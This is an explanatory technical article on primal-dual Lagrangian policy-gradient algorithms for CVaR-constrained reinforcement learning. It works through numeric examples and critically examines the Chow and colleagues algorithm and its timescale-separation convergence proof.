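# Primal-dual Lagrangian algorithms for CVaR-constrained policy optimisation

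## What is a CVaR constraint, and what does a Lagrange multiplier do?

A CVaR constraint is a limit on the average cost of a policy's worst episodes. CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is a measure of risk from finance, applied here to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. A Lagrangian algorithm enforces the limit indirectly. It multiplies the excess over the limit by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adds the product to the cost that the policy should minimise, raising or lowering the multiplier during training. The method is called primal-dual because it updates the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

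### Policies, episodes and costs

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, chooses an action and incurs a cost. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. In practice these action probabilities depend on a vector of adjustable numbers, θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and learning a policy means adjusting θ. An episode is one run of the process from a starting state to an end. Its return is the sum of the rewards or costs from each step, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks the contribution of later steps. Most work in reinforcement learning maximises a return made up of rewards, whereas work on CVaR constraints mostly minimises one made up of costs, which is equivalent up to a change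 of sign.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has an objective cost to minimise and a separate constraint cost that must stay within a limit d. For a warehouse robot, the objective cost might be delivery time and the constraint cost damage to goods. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses this setup, with G as the total objective cost of an episode and J as its total constraint cost. Both vary randomly between episodes, even under a fixed policy. The classical CMDP limits only the mean of the constraint cost, requiring E[J] ≤ d.

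### Why limit the tail and not the mean?

Suppose a policy runs for 20 episodes, and the constraint cost is 4 in 18 of them, 8 in one and 12 in the other. The mean cost is 92/20 = 4.6, which is well below a limit of d = 8, although one episode in twenty exceeds that limit by 50%.

One alternative is to limit a percentile. The value-at-risk (VaR) at confidence level α is the smallest cost level that an episode stays at or below with probability at least α. For α = 0.9 the VaR of the batch is 4, since 18 of the 20 episodes cost no more than that. This policy would therefore also satisfy a limit of 8 on the VaR. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) stress in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that VaR does not measure how costly the episodes above it are. If the worst cost in the batch rose from 12 to 40, the VaR would still be 4, and the mean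 would be only 6. This matters little when the only concern is whether a failure occurs, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and Chow and colleagues treat VaR limits (called chance constraints in engineering) as a separate case for such problems.

The CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of episodes. In the batch, that share is two episodes, so the CVaR is (8 + 12)/2 = 10, which is 2 above the limit of 8. If the worst cost were 40 instead of 12, the CVaR would be 24. The CVaR is never below the mean or the VaR, so a policy that satisfies a CVaR limit also satisfies the same limit on the mean and the VaR.

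Textbooks often define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when several outcomes equal the VaR. In the batch, the VaR is 4 and every episode costs at least 4, so this definition gives 4.6, the mean of the whole batch. Sarykalin and colleagues show how to correct this by including only as much of the group at the VaR as is needed to fill the tail, which can mean counting a fraction of an episode. At α = 0.925, the tail of the batch consists of one and a half episodes, so the CVaR is (12 + ½ × 8)/1.5, or about 10.7.

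The sensitivity that makes CVaR useful also makes it harder to estimate. In this example, CVaR is calculated from only two of the 20 episodes, and the other 18 serve only to identify which episodes are in the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues accordingly find that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and warn that CVaR can perform relatively poorly on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. The problem grows as α approaches 1. At α = 0.99, a batch of 20 episodes contains an average of 0.2 tail episodes. For this reason, Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, proposes importance sampling, which generates rare outcomes more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for the distortion.

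### Turning the tail into an ordinary expectation

Computed directly, CVaR takes two steps: find the VaR, then average what lies beyond it. This is awkward inside a learning algorithm, since the VaR moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round it while working on investment portfolios. They introduce an auxiliary number ν and the function

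H(ν) = ν + E[(J − ν)+] / (1 − α),

where (J − ν)+ is the amount by which J exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. Their theorem is that the CVaR equals the minimum of H(ν) over all ν. For any given ν, H requires nothing more than an ordinary expectation, which a batch of simulated episodes can estimate by a plain average. On the batch of 20, with 1 − α = 0.1, the values are:

| ν | Average excess over ν | H(ν) |
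|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |

The minimum is 10, as expected. Raising ν by a small amount ε shows why the minimising ν is a VaR. The first term of H grows by ε. The excess shrinks by ε in exactly the episodes that cost more than ν, so the second term falls by ε × P(J > ν)/(1 − α). These changes cancel when P(J > ν) = 1 − α, meaning that the worst 1 − α share of episodes lies above ν. At such a ν, H equals ν plus the average excess of those episodes, and this sum is their average cost.

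When ν is below 4, all 20 episodes in the batch lie above it, and H falls by 9 for each unit increase in ν. Between 4 and 8, two episodes lie above ν and H is flat. Beyond 8, only one does, and H rises. H therefore takes its minimum value, the CVaR, at every ν from 4 to 8, and the VaR in the strict sense is the smallest of these, 4. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved this for continuous distributions. Their 2002 sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete ones, which include any finite batch.

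### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The problem is now to minimise E[G] over policies, subject to CVaR(J) ≤ d. Chow and colleagues replace the CVaR with H(ν) and minimise over the policy and ν together, subject to H(ν) ≤ d. The same policies qualify under both constraints. If a policy satisfies the CVaR limit, setting ν to its VaR makes H equal to the CVaR, so H is also within the limit. And because H is never below the CVaR, if any ν brings H within the limit, the CVaR is within it too. A badly chosen ν can therefore make a policy look riskier than it is, but never safer. For example, with a limit of 10.2 the batch would comply, but H(9) would exceed the limit by 0.3.

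H is convex in ν, so a search over ν alone cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. For portfolios, the convexity extends to the investment decision if the loss is convex in that decision, because the investor's choice does not change the probabilities of market movements. A policy, however, changes the probabilities of its own episodes, so the joint problem may not be convex in θ. Prashanth points out that finding the globally best policy is intractable even when the risk measure is variance, which is simpler than CVaR. The algorithms therefore aim for locally optimal policies.

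To handle the limit, Chow and colleagues form the Lagrangian

L(ν, θ, λ) = E[G] + λ (H(ν) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for the maximum over λ of the minimum over θ and ν. Suppose first that λ stays fixed. The policy then faces an ordinary minimisation problem in which each episode costs G plus a penalty of λ(J − ν)+/(1 − α); the remaining terms do not depend on θ. Take ν = 4 and λ = 1 in the batch. The episode of cost 8 carries a penalty of 40 and the one of cost 12 a penalty of 80, while the other 18 carry none. Gradient descent, which moves θ by small steps in the direction that lowers L, therefore presses on the tail and leaves ordinary episodes to the objective.

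The multiplier is updated in the opposite direction, by gradient ascent. L is linear in λ, and its slope is the violation, H(ν) − d. Each update adds a small multiple of the measured violation to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result would be negative. For the current batch, with ν = 4 and a step size of 0.1, the violation is 2, so λ rises by 0.2. If the policy improves until its CVaR is 7, and ν is again at the VaR, λ falls by 0.1 at the next update. The penalty therefore grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks when there is slack. This requires the limit to be attainable, and Chow and colleagues assume that some policy keeps H strictly below d. If every policy exceeded the limit, the violation would never vanish and λ would keep rising.

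### The saddle point

The aim of this double movement is a saddle point, a combination (ν\*, θ\*, λ\*) at which neither descent nor ascent can gain anything alone:

L(ν, θ, λ\*) ≥ L(ν\*, θ\*, λ\*) ≥ L(ν\*, θ\*, λ).

The right-hand inequality must hold for every λ ≥ 0, and the left-hand one for every ν and θ. If the saddle point is local, the left-hand inequality need only hold for ν and θ near ν\* and θ\*.

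Quite a lot follows from these two inequalities. Write v for the violation H(ν\*) − d at the saddle point. In the right-hand inequality the objective cost E[G] is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves λ\*v ≥ λv for every λ ≥ 0. If v were positive, any λ larger than λ\* would break this, so v is at most zero and the policy respects the limit. Now put λ = 0, which gives λ\*v ≥ 0. But λ\* is not negative and v is not positive, so their product cannot exceed zero either. Hence

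λ\* (H(ν\*) − d) = 0.

Complementary slackness means that either the limit is tight, with H(ν\*) equal to d, or the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier settles at a positive value while the CVaR is well below the limit, that is a sign that the algorithm has not reached a saddle point.

The left-hand inequality shows that θ\* is locally optimal among policies that satisfy the limit. If any nearby policy and ν satisfy the limit, their penalty term is zero or negative, so their objective cost is at least their value of L at λ\*. By the inequality, that value is at least L at the saddle point, which equals the objective cost of θ\* by complementary slackness. However, an optimal policy need not belong to a saddle point, and a duality gap is then possible.

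### Why learn the multiplier?

One could pick a penalty weight by hand and leave it there. The difficulty is that the right weight depends on how much objective cost it takes to remove a unit of tail cost, and nobody knows this before training. Imagine that only three policies are available and the limit is d = 8. Policy A has an expected objective cost of 10 and a CVaR of 10, policy B has 13 and 8, and policy C has 20 and 6. B is the right answer, being the cheapest policy within the limit. With ν at each policy's VaR, the Lagrangian takes these values:

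| λ | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 18 | A |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | B |
| 5 | 20 | 13 | 10 | C |

A weight of 1 selects a policy that violates the limit. A weight of 5 selects one that is safer than necessary and has an objective 7 minutes higher than B's. Only weights between 1.5 and 3.5 select B. These bounds show how much the objective changes when the limit moves. Loosening the limit from 8 to 10 would lower the objective by 3 minutes, or 1.5 per unit, while tightening it from 8 to 6 would raise the objective by 7 minutes, or 3.5 per unit. The multiplier is in effect the rate of exchange between the objective and the limit, so it depends on their units. Measuring the objective in seconds instead of minutes changes the useful range to 90 to 210, although the robot and the limit stay the same.

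Gradient ascent on λ finds the useful range automatically. At λ = 0, A is the minimiser and violates the limit by 2. With a step size of 0.1, and a policy that adapts fully between updates, λ reaches 1.6 after eight updates. B then becomes the minimiser, the violation is zero and λ stops changing. If the limit were 11 instead, A would comply from the start and λ would stay at zero, as complementary slackness requires. The designer specifies d, which has a meaning in the application, rather than λ, which has no meaning until the trade-off is known. The step size still needs tuning, because if the objective were in seconds, the same step size would need about 450 updates to reach the useful range.

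### Where the method came from

Primal-dual learning for CMDPs is older than its use with CVaR. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed a method for limits on long-run average costs. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor adjusts the policy and the critic estimates the policy's expected costs. Borkar's analysis uses the theory of updates that run at different speeds and the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. By the envelope theorem, when the policy already minimises the Lagrangian for the current λ, one may ignore the effect of λ on the policy. The slope of the minimised Lagrangian in λ is then just the constraint violation, which makes the ascent rule simple. Borkar's algorithm stored its estimates in a table with one entry per state. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, extended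 the approach to discounted costs and to problems too large for a table.

*Risk-constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar and Jain, 2010) replaces the limit on the mean with a limit on CVaR. The journal version (2014) proposes an iterative offline algorithm and sketches a two-timescale learning variant, with a proof that it converges to the optimal policy. The result holds for a finite horizon and, as Prashanth notes, under the strong assumption that the cost function is separable.

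Researchers first applied policy gradient methods, which adjust θ directly from simulated episodes, to this problem in 2014. Prashanth, in a manuscript first circulated that May, used nested loops to simulate episodes, update the policy for the current λ, and then update λ. In July, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, used the Lagrangian in ν, θ and λ described above and proved convergence to a local saddle point for both discrete and continuous cost distributions. They limited the CVaR of the same cost whose mean the policy minimised. A longer paper by Chow and colleagues, published in a journal in 2017, used separate costs for the objective and the CVaR limit, and added chance constraints.

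## How does the policy gradient algorithm of Chow and colleagues work?

The policy gradient algorithm, Algorithm 1 in Chow and colleagues' paper, searches for a saddle point of the Lagrangian L(ν, θ, λ). In each iteration it runs the current policy for N simulated episodes and records the states, actions, objective cost G and constraint cost J for each episode. From these it estimates the slope of L in θ, ν and λ. It then takes a small step in θ and ν to decrease L and a small step in λ to increase it.

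### The slope in the policy parameters

The gradient with respect to θ is difficult to estimate because θ affects only how probable each episode is, not the episode's G and J. Let ξ stand for an episode and P_θ(ξ) for its probability under the policy. The expected objective cost is the sum of P_θ(ξ)G(ξ) over all possible episodes, so its gradient is the sum of ∇P_θ(ξ)G(ξ). Simulation cannot estimate this sum directly because ∇P_θ(ξ) is not a probability, and so the sum is not an average over episodes.

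The likelihood-ratio trick turns it into one. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P/P, so ∇P equals P∇log P, and

∇E[G] = Σ P_θ(ξ) ∇log P_θ(ξ) G(ξ) = E[G ∇log P_θ(ξ)].

The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state and, for each step k, the policy's probability μ(a_k | x_k; θ) of choosing action a_k in state x_k and the environment's probability of moving on to the next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. Everything else drops out of the gradient:

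s(ξ) = ∇log P_θ(ξ) = Σ_k ∇log μ(a_k | x_k; θ).

Statisticians call s the score. The algorithm can compute it exactly from the policy's own formula, even if nobody knows the transition probabilities of the environment. Applying the same step to the penalty term gives the full gradient:

∇_θ L = E[ s(ξ) × (G + λ(J − ν)+/(1 − α)) ].

A step against this gradient makes the actions in expensive episodes less likely, where "expensive" includes the penalty for tail cost.

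When ν equals the VaR and the costs have a continuous distribution, the part multiplied by λ is the gradient of the CVaR. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived that gradient as a conditional expectation over the tail in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. The usual way to apply their formula is to estimate the VaR and the gradient from the same batch of episodes, but Chow and Ghavamzadeh object that this VaR estimate is biased. In Algorithm 1, ν comes from earlier iterations and does not depend on the current batch, so the batch average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient at that ν.

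### The slope in the VaR parameter

Raising ν lowers the excess (J − ν)+ one for one in the episodes that cost more than ν, and in no others. An episode that costs exactly ν sits on a kink, with slope −1 to the left and 0 to the right. At a kink a convex function has no single derivative, but any slope between the two is a subgradient and can take the derivative's place in descent. Chow and colleagues choose −1, which amounts to counting such episodes as part of the tail. The resulting subgradient is

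λ(1 − P(J ≥ ν)/(1 − α)).

The algorithm estimates the probability as the share of episodes in the batch with J ≥ ν. With α = 0.9, the bracket equals 1 if no episode reaches ν and −9 if all of them do. So ν falls slowly when it is too high, rises quickly when it is too low, and stops changing when a tenth of the episodes reach it. In the batch of 20 from the previous section, a tenth of the episodes reach ν whenever 4 < ν ≤ 8. At ν = 4, all 20 episodes reach ν, so the update raises ν even though 4 already minimises H. This does no harm if the step is small, since H is flat from 4 to 8.

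The resting point depends on 1 − α, but Chow and colleagues mistakenly describe the CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. Their formula gives the average of the worst 1 − α fraction. At α = 0.9, the worst 90% of the batch has an average cost of 84/18, or about 4.7, whereas the formula gives 10. Some of the literature does use α for the size of the tail, so the mistake is easy to make.

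### The slope in the multiplier

The slope in λ is the violation, H(ν) − d, and the algorithm again replaces the expectation in it with a batch average. Computing the CVaR of each batch directly would give an estimate that is too low on average, because the CVaR of a batch is the minimum over ν of that batch's own H, and the average of many minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average. With ν fixed in advance, the estimate averages to the true H(ν), which is never below the true CVaR.

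### The updates and their boundaries

Let ζ_ν, ζ_θ and ζ_λ be the three step sizes, which shrink over time, with ζ_ν eventually much the largest and ζ_λ much the smallest. Writing "avg" for an average over the N episodes, the updates are:

ν ← Γ_N[ ν − ζ_ν λ(1 − share with J ≥ ν / (1 − α)) ]

θ ← Γ_Θ[ θ − ζ_θ avg( s(ξ)(G + λ(J − ν)+/(1 − α)) ) ]

λ ← Γ_Λ[ λ + ζ_λ( ν − d + avg((J − ν)+)/(1 − α) ) ]

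All three right-hand sides use the values of ν, θ and λ from the start of the iteration. Each Γ is a projection, which replaces a value outside a permitted set with the nearest value inside it. The convergence proof relies on these projections to keep the parameters bounded.

The projection keeps ν between −D_max/(1 − γ) and D_max/(1 − γ), where D_max is the largest possible constraint cost of a single step. If D_max is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, this interval runs from −20 to 20. No episode can have a discounted cost outside the interval, so the projection never excludes the VaR. The designer chooses the set Θ for the policy parameters, which must be convex, closed and bounded. In one test, Chow and colleagues confined each of 1,024 parameters to the range from −20 to 20. Such limits can exclude good policies, and the algorithm then finds at best a policy that is locally optimal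 within them.

The algorithm keeps the multiplier λ between 0 and a cap, λ_max. The optimisation problem itself requires the lower bound, since a negative λ would reward violations. The cap is artificial, and it can make the algorithm settle on a policy that violates the limit. Among the three policies of the previous section, policy A violates the limit by 2, and policy B becomes the minimiser only when λ exceeds 1.5. With a cap of 1, λ would rise to 1 and stay there, because the projection would undo every further increase. All the parameters would stop changing while the policy was still A.

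Chow and colleagues call such a point a spurious fixed point. To escape it, they add an outer loop that doubles λ_max and resumes the updates if λ converges to within a small tolerance of λ_max, and otherwise returns the current parameters. One doubling is enough in the example, because λ can then pass 1.5 and the algorithm switches to B. With the objective in seconds, λ would have to exceed 90, which takes seven doublings from a cap of 1. They justify the rule by arguing that the λ of a feasible problem is bounded, so some cap is high enough.

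### One iteration on the batch

Now let ν = 6, λ = 0.5 and d = 8, with α = 0.9 as before. Two of the 20 episodes cost at least 6, which is exactly the tail share of 0.1. The bracket in the ν update is 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0, and ν stays at 6. The penalties in the θ update are:

| Number of episodes | J | Excess over ν | Penalty added to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 30 |

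H(6) is 10, so the violation is 2. With ζ_λ = 0.05, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the next batch were the same, the two penalties would be 12 and 36.

The step in θ depends on what the robot did in each episode. Suppose that it makes a single decision, between a fast route that takes 10 minutes and a slow one that takes 13. It chooses the fast route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single number. At θ = 0, this probability is one half, and the score is +½ for an episode on the fast route and −½ for one on the slow route. Suppose also that the robot took each route ten times and that both costly episodes happened on the fast one.

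The delivery times contribute (10 × ½ × 10 − 10 × ½ × 13)/20 = −0.75 to the gradient, which on its own would raise θ and make the fast route more common. The penalties contribute (½ × 10 + ½ × 30)/20 = 1. The total is 0.25, so with ζ_θ = 0.1, θ falls to −0.025 and the probability of the fast route drops from 0.5 to about 0.494. An increase in λ eventually changes the policy by giving the penalties more weight. If λ had been below 0.375, the time saved would have outweighed the damage and θ would have risen.

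### How noisy is the policy step?

The example also shows how much the θ step depends on chance. If the robot had taken the fast route 11 times and the slow route 9 times, the contribution of the delivery times would have been −0.175 instead of −0.75, although neither route had changed. This happens because Algorithm 1 multiplies each score by the full cost of the episode. Scores average to zero over all episodes, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of that sum is zero, so subtracting a constant from every cost doesn't change the expected gradient. Subtracting the mean time of 11.5 minutes would give −0.75 for either split. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018), a survey of such methods, describes this kind of subtraction for problems with long-run average costs, but Algorithm 1 does not include it.

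Long episodes make the gradient estimate even noisier. The algorithm gives every action in an episode the same weight, so one careless turn at step 60 also penalises every other step. Only averaging over many episodes can identify the turn that caused the damage. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that gradients based on whole episodes can have high variance, and say they developed actor-critic versions for this reason.

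The penalty term is also noisy, since it rests on two episodes out of 20. If the episode of cost 12 had cost 4 instead, the penalties would have contributed only 0.25. The total would have been −0.5, and the policy would have moved towards the risky route. When each episode has a 5% chance of costing 12, about 36% of batches of 20 contain no such episode. A larger batch reduces the noise, and in one test with α = 0.95 Chow and colleagues set N to 500,000, which puts about 25,000 episodes in the tail. A batch that large is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. Chow and colleagues name importance sampling of the tail as future work.

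### What the tail-only signal leaves out

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same weakness in algorithms that optimise the CVaR of the return directly, without a separate objective. These algorithms discard every episode outside the tail, often 95% to 99% of the data in practice. They also suffer from what Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. A good strategy produces good returns, which fall outside the tail, so the algorithm never learns from them.

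Their test case is a maze with a short path and a long one. In 20% of episodes, a guard stands on the short path and demands a payment averaging 32 points, twice the 16-point reward for reaching the target. The long path has the better CVaR. The standard algorithm never found it, because its worst 5% of episodes consisted almost entirely of encounters with the guard and failures to reach the target.

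Algorithm 1 is less exposed to this because G enters the θ update for every episode, so a success that lowers the objective cost still affects the update. The update ignores differences in constraint cost below ν, so an episode with no damage and one with damage of 4 both receive a penalty of zero. A CVaR limit is meant to work this way, but it can leave the algorithm with no gradient signal for reducing the risk.

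Suppose that an untrained policy incurs a constraint cost of 12 in 15 of 20 episodes and 4 in the other five. The VaR and the CVaR are both 12, which violates the limit of 8. But with ν at 12, no episode's cost exceeds ν, so every episode's penalty is λ × 0. The multiplier λ rises by 0.2 per iteration at the step size used above, but this has no effect on the policy. Even if the number of episodes with a cost of 4 doubled from five to ten, the CVaR would stay at 12, because the worst tenth of episodes would still have a cost of 12.

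Greenberg and colleagues call this flat stretch a tail barrier. In their maze, about 90% of the standard algorithm's episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and so had the same low return. They prove that for pure CVaR optimisation the probability of escaping the barrier shrinks exponentially with the batch size and with the square of the difference between the barrier's width and the tail's. With a tail of 5%, a barrier of 25% and batches of 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

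That bound does not apply directly to Algorithm 1, where the objective keeps changing the policy and ν fluctuates around the VaR. When ν falls slightly below 12, the 15 bad episodes receive a small penalty and the five good ones receive none, which gives the algorithm some signal to avoid the bad ones. But if the objective favours the bad episodes, little moves the policy off the plateau. Doubling λ_max then does not reliably help, even if a policy elsewhere satisfies the constraint.

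One remedy, from Greenberg and colleagues, is to treat the whole batch as the tail at the start of training and gradually shrink the tail to its intended size, while sampling difficult conditions more often. A low starting λ has a somewhat similar effect in Algorithm 1, because the objective then largely determines the early updates. More recently, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term based on the quantiles of the return, so that episodes outside the tail also contribute.

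### When the multiplier is zero

The subgradient in ν is multiplied by λ. At λ = 0, the Lagrangian is E[G], which does not depend on ν, so the ν update does nothing. The policy still changes to improve the objective, so ν can end up far from the current VaR. When λ is positive, the effective step size for ν is ζ_ν × λ, so ν adapts fifty times more slowly at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 0.5.

A stale ν makes H overstate the CVaR, but this is often harmless. If ν stops at 6 and the policy improves until 18 episodes cost 1 and two cost 3, the CVaR is 3 while H(6) is 6. Both are below the limit of 8, so λ correctly stays at zero. If ν had stopped at 9, H would be at least 9 for any policy, since the excess cannot be negative. The algorithm would register a violation that does not exist, and λ would start to rise. A positive λ would also make ν fall until the apparent violation disappeared. In the meantime,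 the policy would receive no penalty, because no episode costs more than 9.

A ν that is too low has a stronger effect. Suppose ν stopped at 2 during a period of low costs, and the policy then drifted until it produced the original batch. The true violation is 2, but H(2) = 2 + 2.6/0.1 = 28, so the measured violation is 20. With ζ_λ = 0.05, λ rises from 0 to 1 instead of to 0.1. If ν is still near 2 at the next policy step, each of the 18 ordinary episodes receives a penalty of about 20, and the two in the tail receive 60 and 100. Until ν rises enough, the algorithm penalises ordinary costs that the limit was not meant to restrict.

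Both errors are on the side of caution. A stale ν cannot make the algorithm miss a real constraint violation, although an unlucky batch can. But for a period λ is higher than it needs to be, and the policy may be too conservative.

Prashanth avoids the dependence by leaving λ out of the VaR update. A positive λ changes how fast ν approaches the minimum of H but not where that minimum lies, so the update without λ has the same target and keeps tracking it when λ = 0. His algorithm also estimates the CVaR separately with a running average, which it uses to update λ. This estimate needs its own step size, so the algorithm's variables update at four different speeds instead of three.

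### The version for chance constraints

A chance constraint limits only the probability of a bad episode, so it needs no VaR parameter. It requires that P(J ≥ c) ≤ δ, where the designer chooses the cost threshold c and the permitted probability δ. Chow and colleagues adapt Algorithm 1 by replacing the excess cost with an indicator that is 1 if the episode's cost reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then λ for every episode with J ≥ c, and the slope in λ is the share of such episodes minus δ. The θ update and the projections otherwise work as before.

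With c = 8 and δ = 0.05, the share of costly episodes in the batch is 0.1, which exceeds the limit by 0.05. Starting from λ = 0.5, each costly episode receives a penalty of 0.5, and a step size of 0.05 raises λ to 0.5025. A probability limit can't be exceeded by more than 1, so λ needs larger steps or more time to become large enough to matter against delivery times of 10 minutes. If the worst episode had a cost of 40 instead of 12, its penalty would still be 0.5, whereas in the CVaR version with ν = 6 it would rise from 30 to 170.

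## Why should updates at different speeds converge, and what is proved?

Algorithm 1 updates ν, the policy and λ together, although the best ν depends on the policy, the best policy depends on λ, and the direction in which λ should move depends on both ν and the policy. Chow and colleagues nevertheless state in Theorem 7 that the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. Their proof relies on timescale separation, which means choosing step sizes so that one variable has practically settled before another moves. This lets them deal with ν, θ and λ one at a time.

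### From noisy steps to a smooth flow

The ordinary-differential-equation (ODE) method applies to updates of the form

x ← x + a(k) (f(x) + noise),

where a(k) is the step size at iteration k, f(x) is the average direction of the step, and the noise has mean zero whatever happened before. Without the noise, this is Euler's method for solving the equation dx/dt = f(x) on a computer. The solution of that equation is a smooth flow, and small steps follow it closely. If the flow comes to rest at some point and the noise averages out, the update should come to rest there too.

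The step sizes a(k) must satisfy two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, because otherwise the steps could shrink too fast for x to reach its target. The sum of their squares must be finite, because the variance of the noise in step k is proportional to a(k)², and the total noise from the remaining steps must eventually become negligible. Step sizes of the form k^−p satisfy both conditions if 0.5 < p ≤ 1.

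A running average is the simplest example. When observation k arrives, the average moves 1/k of the way towards it. If the observations are independent with mean m, the flow is dx/dt = m − x, which approaches m exponentially, and the average also converges to m. Step k advances the flow's time by only 1/k, so the first 10,000 steps cover about 9.8 units of time, and the next unit takes about 17,000 more steps.

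### Two variables at different speeds

Now suppose that there are two variables:

x ← x + a(k) (f(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + b(k) (g(x, y) + noise)

If b(k)/a(k) tends to zero, y barely moves in the time x takes to settle. So x follows dx/dt = f(x, y) with y held constant, and approaches a resting point x\*(y). Over the much longer time y takes to move, x stays close to x\*(y), and y follows dy/dt = g(x\*(y), y).

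Chapter 6 of Borkar's textbook *Stochastic Approximation* (2008) turns this into a theorem, on which the later method of reward-constrained policy optimisation also relies. It concludes that x and y converge with probability 1 to x\*(y\*) and y\* under these conditions:

- f and g are Lipschitz, meaning that their rate of change has a fixed bound.
- The noise has mean zero given the past, and a finite variance.
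- Both step sizes satisfy the two conditions on sums, and b(k)/a(k) tends to zero.
- x and y stay bounded.
- For every fixed y, the fast flow has a stable resting point x\*(y), which is a Lipschitz function of y.
- The slow flow has a stable resting point y\*.

Chow and colleagues' version requires only that the resting points be locally stable, meaning that they attract the flow from nearby. This is too weak for the conclusion, because if the fast flow has two stable resting points for the same y, x may end up at either, and x\*(y) is not a single function. The theorem then applies only to runs that enter the neighbourhood of one resting point and stay there. This matters for θ, since a policy can have many local optima.

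### A schedule for ν, θ and λ

In Algorithm 1, ν is the fastest variable, θ comes next and λ is the slowest. The following schedule satisfies all the conditions on step sizes:

| Variable | Step size | Value at k = 10,000 | Sum of the first 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν | k^−0.6 | 0.004 | 98 |
| θ | k^−0.8 | 0.0006 | 27 |
| λ | k^−1 | 0.0001 | 9.8 |

The separation develops slowly. After 10,000 iterations, each step size is only 6.3 times the next one down, and a ratio of 100 takes ten billion iterations. The designer can widen the gap by multiplying the step sizes by constants, but the theorem concerns only the limit, so it doesn't help in choosing them. An actor-critic version needs a fourth, even larger step size for the critic, such as k^−0.55, which is about 0.006 at k = 10,000.

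### The steps of the proof

For each variable, the proof uses the Lagrangian L as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along the flow until the flow comes to rest.

With θ and λ fixed, L is convex in ν but has kinks, so Chow and colleagues use a differential inclusion, a version of an ODE that permits any of the possible slopes at a kink. L falls along the solutions of this inclusion until ν minimises it. If λ is positive, the minimising ν is a VaR of the current policy.

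The policy parameters follow dθ/dt = −∇_θL, evaluated at the settled ν. Along this flow, L changes at the rate −‖∇_θL‖², so it falls until the gradient is zero. If θ reaches the edge of the permitted set Θ, the projection removes the outward part of the movement, and L still cannot rise.

The multiplier then moves as if ν and θ had already settled for its current value. By the envelope theorem, it climbs the function L\*(λ), which is the value of L once ν and θ have settled. For the three policies A, B and C from the first section, L\*(λ) is the smallest of 10 + 2λ, 13 and 20 − 2λ. It rises until λ = 1.5, stays flat until 3.5 and then falls, so λ stops once it reaches the range where B is the minimiser.

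Suppose λ settles at a value λ\* below its cap. Then H(ν\*) cannot be above d, because λ would still be rising, and it can be below d only if λ\* is zero, because otherwise λ would be falling. The policy therefore satisfies the limit, and complementary slackness holds. If ν\* and θ\* also form a local minimum of L at λ\*, then (ν\*, θ\*, λ\*) is a local saddle point, and θ\* is locally optimal among the policies that satisfy the limit. Chow and colleagues use the same argument for chance constraints, with two speeds instead of three because there is no ν.

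### Does the policy have to stop at a minimum?

The claim that θ\* and ν\* form a local minimum is the weak point, because a zero gradient does not ensure one. For example, when L = θ³, gradient descent from θ = 0.5 converges to 0, although every negative θ has a lower L.

Chow and colleagues try to exclude such cases by contradiction. They suppose that some point near θ\* has a lower L, and argue that the flow from that point would lead to θ\*, which is impossible because L cannot rise along the flow. The argument is circular, because the flow is guaranteed to lead to θ\* only if θ\* attracts all nearby points, and an earlier step of the proof established this attraction by assuming that θ\* is a local minimum. In the example, the flow from θ = −0.1 moves away from 0.

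In practice, noise tends to push θ past a point like this one. Proving this would require the noise to act in every direction in which L falls, which the theorem does not assume.

Another problem is that the proof treats the settled ν as a Lipschitz function of θ. Chow and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and a bounded episode length, so J can take only finitely many values and the VaR moves in jumps. Suppose an episode costs 12 with probability p and 4 otherwise. At α = 0.9, the VaR is 4 if p is at most 0.1, and 12 if p is larger.

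ν moves slowly close to the jump. At p = 0.11 and λ = 0.5, with the step size of 0.004 from the table, it rises by about 0.0002 per iteration and would take about 40,000 iterations to get from 4 to 12. The gap may be repairable, but Chow and colleagues do not make the argument. The CVaR of this policy is 4 + 80p up to p = 0.1 and 12 beyond it, so the curve bends downwards at the jump, and descent tends to move away from such a point on one side or the other.

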